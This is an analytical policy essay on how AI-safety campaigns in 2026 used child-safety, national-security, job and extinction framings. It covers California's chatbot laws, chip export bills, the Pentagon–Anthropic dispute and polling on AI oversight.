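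OpenAI responded to Common Sense Media's ballot measure with a rival that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Both measures included a clause that the one with more "yes" votes would win. On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said in its announcement of the deal that it had written the joint text, which included age checks, parental controls and a ban on advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

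Groups that had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media learned that its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated alone with OpenAI. On February 4, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) sent legislators a letter of objection from eight organizations, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, Children Now and the Transparency Coalition. Most of their objections concerned who could hold a company responsible, and for what. Adam's Law, passed seven months later, is stronger than the measure on most of these points.

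| | Joint ballot measure, as its critics read it | Adam's Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms | Serious physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Also romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation |
| Who can sue | Only the attorney general, with no class actions | Families too, for several kinds of violation |
| Age checks | Companies could substitute their own system | Companies must use the age signal required by an earlier state law |
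| Warning parents | When the system decides that a child "will" suffer severe harm, with exceptions | When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the operator knows that a child has self-harmed |
| Audits | Independent, but the public could not see the reports | Independent, with findings sent to the attorney general |

The critics also worried that the measure would be hard to change. Once voters approved it, legislators could amend it only with a two-thirds majority and only in ways that furthered its purposes. John Bennett, who leads the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, thought this might be why OpenAI wanted the measure. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two," he said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

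Common Sense Media answered that the measure would still be the strongest law of its kind in the country. Steyer had said he would use any political tool that got children most of what they needed. He had just lost a bill to a veto, and the deal offered audits and age checks with the backing of a company that had fought him.

The measure never reached voters. On February 12, Fairplay, a child-safety group, and Encode AI, an AI safety group founded by young people, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with it. In a joint statement published by Fairplay (2026), they promised to fight any bill that copied the measure. Others were less sure it was finished. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined a coalition letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely. The signers noted that, by OpenAI's count, more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That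 number means the company cannot treat such conversations as rare, though it does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media turned to the legislature, and their campaign committee asked other children's groups to endorse a list of policy goals. Some of these groups did not know that OpenAI was paying for the committee, and at least two withdrew when they found out. One leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a public filing in California, lists the committee as sponsored by the company, but a small nonprofit is unlikely to check such filings before endorsing child safety goals.

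OpenAI then helped negotiate Adam's Law. Sam Altman, its chief executive, tried to speak with Newsom about the bill in its last days (Novak, *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, 2026). According to Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026), Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the negotiations, and Anthropic got out of the bill's requirements because it does not allow users under 18.

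A separate deal split the coalition, but the members who refused it probably ended up with a stronger law. The threat of a ballot measure may have led OpenAI to negotiate, and the critics kept its first offer from becoming permanent, but it is unclear how much each mattered. Encode's part in the dispute is also evidence that AI safety and child-safety groups can work together when both object to a company writing its own rules. In October, a youth-led AI safety group published goals that combined preventing catastrophic risk with protections for young users (Gold's *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (2026)).

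The episode also points to a weakness in a frame that everyone accepts. No company wants to campaign against children's safety, so companies have a strong incentive to endorse it and then try to shape the definitions in bills. OpenAI opposed state AI laws in 2025 and was shaping them a year later. Google has been helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of its products (McQue, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, 2026). A coalition built on this frame needs lawyers more than rallies, because it has to notice small changes in a bill's wording.

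### The argument over age checks

Age checks could drive privacy and free-expression groups out of a child-safety coalition. To keep children off a service, a company must check the age of every user, including adults. If it asks for identity documents or face scans, it creates a collection of personal data that hackers would want to steal. In 2025, hackers who broke into a contractor for Discord, a chat platform, may have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos. People may also stop asking a service about abortion, sexuality or debt if they think the company can link the question to their name. Many adults lack a suitable document, and software that guesses age from a face makes most of its mistakes near the cutoff.

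Free-expression groups add that young people have rights of their own. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged Newsom to veto a social media bill, which he signed on the same day as Adam's Law. The foundation argued that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would ban under-16s from social media altogether and cut them off from essential information. A ban on chatbots could also cut off information for teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

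In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and bans did not work for social media, yet legislators are copying them into nearly 100 state chatbot bills. These bills could create a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without making children safer. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, would prefer transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

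Supporters of age verification for chatbots reply that the law already requires age checks for alcohol and gambling, and that a company can't protect minors if it doesn't know which users are minors. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age. But that ruling concerned material that states may keep from minors, and most of what teenagers discuss with chatbots falls outside that category.

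Adam's Law offers a partial solution to the conflict between checking ages and protecting privacy. Under an earlier California law, AB 1043, a parent enters a child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device then passes apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. The chatbot company never sees a passport or a face. But the system doesn't verify the age entered, so a child who sets up a device alone can lie. More reliable checks generally need more personal information, although cryptographic methods that prove someone's age without revealing their identity could ease the conflict.

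Privacy groups can also support child-safety laws. EPIC has published its own model chatbot bill, and it objected to OpenAI's measure partly because the measure limited families' ability to sue. A campaign can probably keep such groups' support if it asks for liability, audits and safer default settings, but may lose it by putting identity checks first.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

A Conservative government passed Britain's Online Safety Act, a child-safety law, in October 2023, and Labour kept it after winning power the next year. The law has faced a backlash. Since July 2025, services that carry pornography or content encouraging suicide or self-harm have had to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing this material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

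Opposition grew as soon as adults encountered the checks. Many people installed virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. A petition for repeal gathered more than 500,000 signatures, and Reform UK, the populist party leading many polls, promised to scrap the act. The foundation that runs Wikipedia challenged some of the regulations in court and lost. The government refused to repeal the act.

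The government then moved to extend the act. Ministers had drafted the bill before ChatGPT existed, so it covered only chatbots that searched the web or let users share content. The scandal in early 2026 over sexualized images made with Grok gave the government a reason to widen the law, only months after the petition to abolish it. The government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content.

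Reform may find its promise hard to keep. The *UK Compass* found that voters in the most closely contested seats were more inclined than the country as a whole to support Reform, and also held stronger views on children's safety. The party can attack age checks as an intrusion on adults, but some of the voters it needs want children protected.

American campaigners can't expect all of this to carry over. Britain has no First Amendment, a government with a majority can pass most of what it wants, and Ofcom already had staff and powers. In the United States, a child-safety law has to survive court challenges and any attempt at preemption, though federal plans to override state AI laws have tended to exempt child safety.

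British campaigners have also stayed active since the Online Safety Act passed. Ian Russell helped make the case for the act after his daughter Molly died in 2017, aged 14, having seen large amounts of self-harm content online. The charity founded in her memory now argues that Ofcom enforces the act too timidly.

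## National security and competition with China

Congress passes a defense bill every year, but by August 2026 it had passed no law on children and chatbots. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has happened in that bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. A campaign that leads with national security therefore has a route into law that campaigns about jobs or extinction mostly lack. It has less control over what the law will do, because legislators can interpret "national security" as a reason to test AI models, to keep chips away from China, or to leave American companies alone.

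### Three messages with one name

The weapons message is that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen or a hostile state break into a power grid. This is a direct argument for testing, since the only way to tell whether a model gives that kind of help is to try to get it. Government has an obvious role in the tests because much of what experts know about weapons is secret.

The theft message is that rivals will steal or buy American technology. It supports limits on chip exports and security standards that would stop spies from copying a model. A newer version concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the administration already has several tools to stop Chinese companies from doing this.

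A leading argument against oversight is that the United States must win the race to the most powerful AI, so anything that slows American companies helps China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that talk of an arms race restrains regulation at home and reduces international efforts to toothless statements of principle.

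Technology companies have promoted the race message for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump just after his inauguration that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company stood to gain, which helps explain why legislators hear the claim so often but doesn't make it false.

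A campaigner can't easily use one of these messages without also conveying the others. Someone who hears that China is trying to steal American models also learns that the models are worth stealing and that China wants to catch up, and those two points make up most of the argument for racing China on AI.

### Would voters give up the lead?

No experiment appears to have compared a message about China with messages about jobs, children or extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about weapons but none about China. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

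The nearest thing is an experiment from 2018, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. All the participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
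- Stephen Hawking appeared in place of Musk, with the same warning and an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a detectable effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead changed little, but the control group had also just read that a race was under way, so this result does not show that the race message is weak. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and included no question about regulating American companies.

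Its most useful result may be that people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. There was almost no correlation between the two answers (−0.05). More recent polls suggest that people feel the same way about leading and regulating. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated how concerned they would be if China led at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China, so the worry is probably about China rather than AI. If so, explaining how AI works won't do much to reduce it.

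Polls that make Americans choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China have produced different results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though most thought AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead.

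Wording could account for much of this difference. A voter can favor "stricter rules" and still hope to stay ahead, but "slow down" sounds like a real sacrifice. The race argument is therefore likely to do more damage to a campaign for a pause than to one for testing, and to do most of it among the Republicans whom a bipartisan coalition needs. (Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.)

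### The alliance against Nvidia

Security hawks and AI safety groups have worked together most visibly on export controls. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced models, wants to sell them to China.

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, urged the Senate in a joint letter to keep the measure in the defense bill. Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, also supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025).

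Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration thought it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. Some independent analysts also criticized it. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that it would speed up China's own AI effort and keep American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. The Senate passed the measure as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but the House version lacked it, and negotiators left it out that December.

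The alliance came back with stronger bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026, three of them were due to go into the Senate's next defense bill. The table lists their contents as described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
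| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Left out of the 2025 defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access to chips in overseas data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | Same |
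| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules | Same, with softer rules on servicing |

A scandal helped build support for limits on China's access to Nvidia chips. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a "developing consensus" in favor of limits. Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reports that Huang soon returned to his job after Trump vouched for him. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott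 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to add the bills to the defense package, which Congress still had to pass.

The three bills were already under way in July, so the scandal did not cause the alliance's recovery. The alliance included both Banks and Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most liberal Democrats. It had survived a defeat, heavy lobbying and opposition from a Republican White House, more than most AI coalitions have withstood.

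Voters lean the same way, though less strongly than Banks suggested when he said that more than 60% of Americans were against sending the highest-end chips to China. In the Reagan Institute's survey, 57% supported strict limits on those sales and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). On another question, 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in advanced AI over letting American companies sell abroad. The interviews took place just after the midterm elections, as the Nvidia scandal was unfolding, and that timing may have raised both figures.

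But none of these bills would require anyone to test a frontier model or audit its developer. They restrict companies that sell chips and equipment, and American AI developers could benefit from having fewer foreign competitors for chips. Location tracking comes closest to oversight, because governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful models would need to know where the chips were. ARI's president, Brad Carson, presented the GAIN AI Act as "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security". That argument was a sensible way to win votes, but it gives senators no new reason to support checks on American companies.

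### Government tests for weapons risks

The weapons message has done more for oversight of developers. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release. Trump's Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

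The security framing probably helped the British and American AI institutes survive, but the British institute dropped subjects that matter to civil-rights groups, and the American institute's tests depended on companies' consent. The public might accept stronger oversight. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for tests designed by the government.

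### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, but this did not protect it when it disagreed with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department.

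Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

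That reasoning could apply well beyond one contract. A developer can enforce safety limits if it can refuse certain uses, monitor what customers do or change a model after selling it. But a military customer may see these powers as a way for a supplier to switch off the military's equipment.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Many people who distrust AI companies would not want one of them deciding how the armed forces operate. But the government was not proposing public rules on autonomous weapons or surveillance to replace Anthropic's limits, so a complete win for the government would have removed those limits without replacing them.

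Three months later, the Commerce Department used export law against the same company. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, the department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut down both models for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned only on June 30. The company said the letter didn't describe the security concern in detail. Lawyers doubt that a foreigner using a model on an American server counts as an export, since the software never leaves the country.

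This was a drastic, binding outside check on a frontier developer. Rasser argues it shows that without a proper process, the government has to choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down based on untested claims. He proposes an agency that would apply the same process to every developer, with powers set by law, proportionate remedies and protection against capture by industry.

### Allies the frame can cost

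Civil-liberties groups have reason to be wary, because governments often exempt security agencies from the rules they make for everyone else. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and digital-rights groups fought that exemption. Classified tests raise a similar problem, because the public may never learn what a model did or whether the government kept using it anyway.

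Antiwar groups object to helping the military at all. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The wider public is more accepting of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found no categorical opposition to it across six scenarios. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. A security campaign may therefore lose the antiwar organizers who run petitions and marches, even if it doesn't lose many voters.

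Unions have reason to be wary of framing AI as a national security issue. In March 2025, Trump cited national security when he ordered an end to collective bargaining at many federal agencies. Workers who lost union contracts that way may not welcome the framing, especially if secrecy would keep them from learning what software their employer uses.

People who want an agreement with China need officials in both countries to believe that the other side might keep a promise. A campaign that describes China mainly as a thief makes that less likely. Beijing has already condemned the chip bills as an attack on global supply chains. This framing can also put off researchers born in China, some of whom would work on safety tests.

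### The hawks' reply

Hawks answer that caution requires a lead. If China is only weeks behind, an American company that stops to fix a dangerous model may lose its place to a Chinese company whose model has the same fault. On this view, chip controls allow time for safety work. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that the United States might pace its development, provided it makes a serious effort to secure equal restraint from China. This position is very different from Cruz's, and it leaves room for a deal between hawks and people who fear extinction.

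The strength of the race argument against a rule depends largely on how the rule would affect the American lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a testing law delays every release by a month. The lead falls to five months and stays there, as long as work on the next model continues during the test. A one-year pause that China did not join would put American companies six months behind. So the race argument is strong against a one-sided pause and fairly weak against short tests. The argument against tests gets stronger if companies need each finished model to help build the next one and the law makes them wait before using it themselves, because then the delays add up.

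The race message also relies on the assumption that China will not regulate AI. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States among the seven countries covered in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, so this finding is weak evidence about what the government will do, but it counts against the idea that only Western publics want limits.

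### Access and control

Campaigners who choose the security frame gain access to powerful committees, Republican votes and a bill that Congress almost always passes. These advantages matter a lot when other AI bills stall. But a few leaders decide what stays in the bill, often in private. The GAIN AI Act was dropped in negotiations after passing the Senate, and the 2026 bills had to wait for one committee chairman.

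The campaigner also loses control over how officials use any new powers. For a campaign about frontier models, the weapons message is the safest of the three because it requires testing the model and doesn't depend on beating a rival. The bill should still specify who runs the tests, what they must publish and how a developer can appeal. If it only declares AI a security matter, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department will decide those questions.

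## Matching the framing to the policy requested

People who accept a warning about AI often have a remedy in mind already. Someone worried about work thinks of retraining or a tax on automation, a parent thinks of age limits, and a senator worried about China thinks of export controls. Someone who fears losing control of AI thinks of mandatory tests or a pause. A campaign for oversight of frontier AI therefore needs to check who would have to comply with the remedy its warning brings to mind.

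| Framing | Remedy | Whom it binds | Check on frontier AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss | Retraining, unemployment insurance, automation taxes | Governments, and companies that replace workers | No |
| Job loss | Limits on monitoring and automated decisions at work | Employers | No |
| Child safety | Age checks and parental controls | Companies with young users | No |
| Child safety | Audits of chatbots, liability for harm | Companies with young users | Partly, for harms to minors |
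| National security (theft) | Export controls | Sellers of chips and equipment | No |
| National security (theft) | Cybersecurity rules | AI developers | Yes, against theft |
| National security (weapons) | Required tests before release | AI developers | Yes |
| National security (race with China) | Fewer rules for American companies | Nobody | No |
| Extinction | Required tests, a way to shut systems down, a pause or ban | AI developers | Yes |
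| Environment | Local bans on data centers | Builders of data centers | No |

The same framing can support different policies. A child-safety campaign can ask for parental controls or for audits, but only audits let an outsider inspect the company. Debates about jobs quickly turn to money. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht discussed whether to pay for the transition with corporate income taxes or with taxes on tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process. Either tax could raise a lot of money without anyone inspecting a model.

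### Does support for a safeguard depend on the framing?

A mismatch between framing and policy would matter less if people supported the same safeguards whatever they feared. Participants in the Engagious focus groups backed tests and incident reports whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports something similar from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute designed and ran the poll itself, using volunteers from online panels. The poll asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support was at least 59% each time.

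| What the question offered | Support for oversight | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| More safety review, or more help for companies to develop AI quickly | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
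| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The 78% came from a lopsided choice between "no regulation", which would make users responsible for all illegal activity, and "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to keep their models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The institute says it paired options with their strongest objections, but neither option here mentioned cost, delay or China. Support ranged from 59% to 71% on three other questions that did include opponents' arguments about slower innovation and government control.

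This is good evidence that majority support holds when the wording changes, but it is not quite a test of framing. The eight questions differ in the policy as well as the reason given for it, and although the institute mentions split-sample experiments, it gives no separate sample sizes for these questions. A proper test would describe the same law to everyone and vary only the harm it is meant to prevent.

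The institute also calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls, but the full results in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) include wider gaps. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to want drug-style review, and 17 points more likely to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation. Republicans were nine points more likely to support national security tests, though with only about 340 people from each party, that gap could be due to chance.

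The most popular item was the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," with 86% agreeing and 6% disagreeing. The statement didn't mention costs or a mechanism, and in the published questionnaire it follows two others about losing control of AI. An off switch could mean cutting off access to chips, restricting a model already in use, or shutting down power to a data center. These would need different laws, and a legislator can't tell from the 86% which one to write.

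Support for a remedy also depends on the alternatives. Respondents preferred the temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for keeping data centers out of the respondent's own community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative became data centers with "AI guardrails", such as safety and transparency rules. Those rules would not reduce a data center's noise, so some of the opposition may be to AI itself rather than to the building. But the package also included help for displaced workers, and the poll can't separate the effects of its parts.

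Only 16% of respondents thought states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law. Many more than 16% might therefore accept a federal law replacing state ones, as long as the federal law existed first. Polls from sponsors with different concerns found similar resistance to blocking the states. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters opposed a ten-year block on state AI laws, including half of Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies, which focuses on AI's effects on families, found three-to-one opposition.

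The seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, comes closer to isolating the subject people have in mind. In December 2025, 14,239 people compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks of each use. The question was "Which of these two proposals for regulating AI in [domain] do you prefer?" The proposals varied at random in three ways:

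- their purpose was "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI";
- government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would be national or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal for AI in the workplace or policing if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, and 14 points more likely for AI in warfare. Each person judged all three uses, but the preference for safety was about the same whichever use they judged first. Across the three uses, the preference was 17 points in the United States, 22 in Britain and close to zero in China.

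The subject did affect who people wanted to make the rules. They preferred governments to technology firms by about five points in policing and three in warfare. For the workplace, the difference was under one point and not statistically significant. That is a concern for campaigns on jobs, because a company that writes its own rules is not under oversight. However, the study did not cover children or extinction, and its "safety" proposals were too general to show what people think of audits or tests.

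Some policies divide the parties however a campaign presents them. In the seven-country study, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in May whether to coordinate AI policy with other countries or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. This split is a problem mainly for the extinction framing, since a pause in one country would leave the danger in others.

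Fear may also make support for regulation more political. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, found that views on regulation were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI as a risk, while those who saw it as an opportunity tended to judge policies on their content. These correlations are a reason to describe both the danger and the safeguard clearly.

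### Can laws on familiar harms grow into frontier oversight?

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that jobs and children are not the whole problem. They recommend starting there because they expect the resulting laws to reach further. Their argument has three steps:

1. Harms that people already recognize lead them to put pressure on politicians.
2. Politicians respond with tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers.
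3. Once these institutions exist, governments can extend them to larger risks, including catastrophic ones.

Their model is environmental policy, where worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one lasting agenda. They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

California passed its chatbot laws after the deaths of teenagers, which supports the first step. Job loss supports it less well, because many people worry about their work but legislators mostly respond with plans to adopt AI faster.

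The second step took California two attempts. According to Tech Policy Press, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support for the first chatbot law, SB 243, after legislators weakened it, and rallied around the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* explains that the ballot measure that followed took much of its content from the vetoed bill and added independent safety audits. Adam's Law later included audits too. So the campaigners did not settle for a weak first law, which is mildly encouraging for this step, but they also had an organization able to threaten a statewide vote.

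There is much less evidence for the third step. The merged ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have had auditors review companies' compliance with "the child safety requirements". Those auditors would need to know how a chatbot treats a 14-year-old. An auditor looking for loss of control would need to examine models that the company has not released and find out how its own staff use them. Adam's Law also has a gap in coverage, because its requirements don't apply to Anthropic, a leading developer.

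The order of events in California is also a problem for the argument. Fortune (2025) describes SB 53 as requiring major AI companies to disclose how they will reduce catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it weeks before the first chatbot law, so the chatbot law cannot have led to it.

Institutions built to oversee one kind of AI might still help oversee another, through the people who work in them. In the same week as Adam's Law, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for outside audits and assessments of AI. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent audits (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Newsom justified the bills by the "scale and potential consequences" of AI in general (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). If auditors gain experience on chatbots, the state will have trained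 people who could audit frontier models, but legislators would still have to pass a law giving them access.

Britain's Online Safety Act is a better example of a law whose scope expanded, but Ofcom will not use the Act's extension to chatbots to test whether a model can resist shutdown.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that reform could stop at age restrictions, content warnings or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without building any capacity to govern AI. Companies could also dismiss the whole concern as a moral panic. They think spillover depends on campaigners deliberately presenting each harm as evidence of a wider failure.

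In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht explains why politicians might prefer to stop early. Politicians help a movement because its members may vote for them. If those members joined over jobs, a bill about jobs wins their votes more reliably than a bill about model testing, and a vague bill may win them with little effort. Leicht adds that road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Since a fall in extinction risk can't be counted, leaders who change their demands as the technology changes may look like traitors to their own members. He proposes narrow groups instead, each asking for what its members really want. He cites Encode, which used its standing as a youth group to support laws against sexual images of children.

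### Is it honest to lead with another harm?

Some campaigners who talk about jobs or chatbots are mainly afraid of extinction. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for them to say so:

- People notice when someone argues for a concern that he thinks is secondary, and they stop trusting him.
- Hiding the concern is probably unnecessary, because officials respond well to plain talk about superintelligence.
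- The remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the largest one.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses AI safety campaigners of recruiting conservatives under false pretenses. It calls "safety" the most elastic word in Washington, able to mean child protection one moment and suppression of speech the next. The article shows how opponents can exploit a gap between a campaign's public message and its private motive, though it is hostile and partisan and doesn't establish that anyone lied.

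The second reason depends on the audience. Soares describes a dinner where other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence killing everyone, perhaps within three years. That fits ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians. But Soares reports in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people sometimes tell him such officials are only repeating what their supporters want to hear. A few dinner conversations also can't outweigh the message tests, in which the public ranked extinction last.

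John Sherman, who runs a group that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people, takes the opposite view in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He says openly that extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners have to reach the subject by "side roads" such as children and data centers. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, denies that these are separate issues. He sees lost jobs and surveillance as symptoms of the same underlying problem, unaccountable investors and executives. Someone who believes that can start with jobs without hiding anything. McCoy's description fits less well if the danger is technical, since a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a model.

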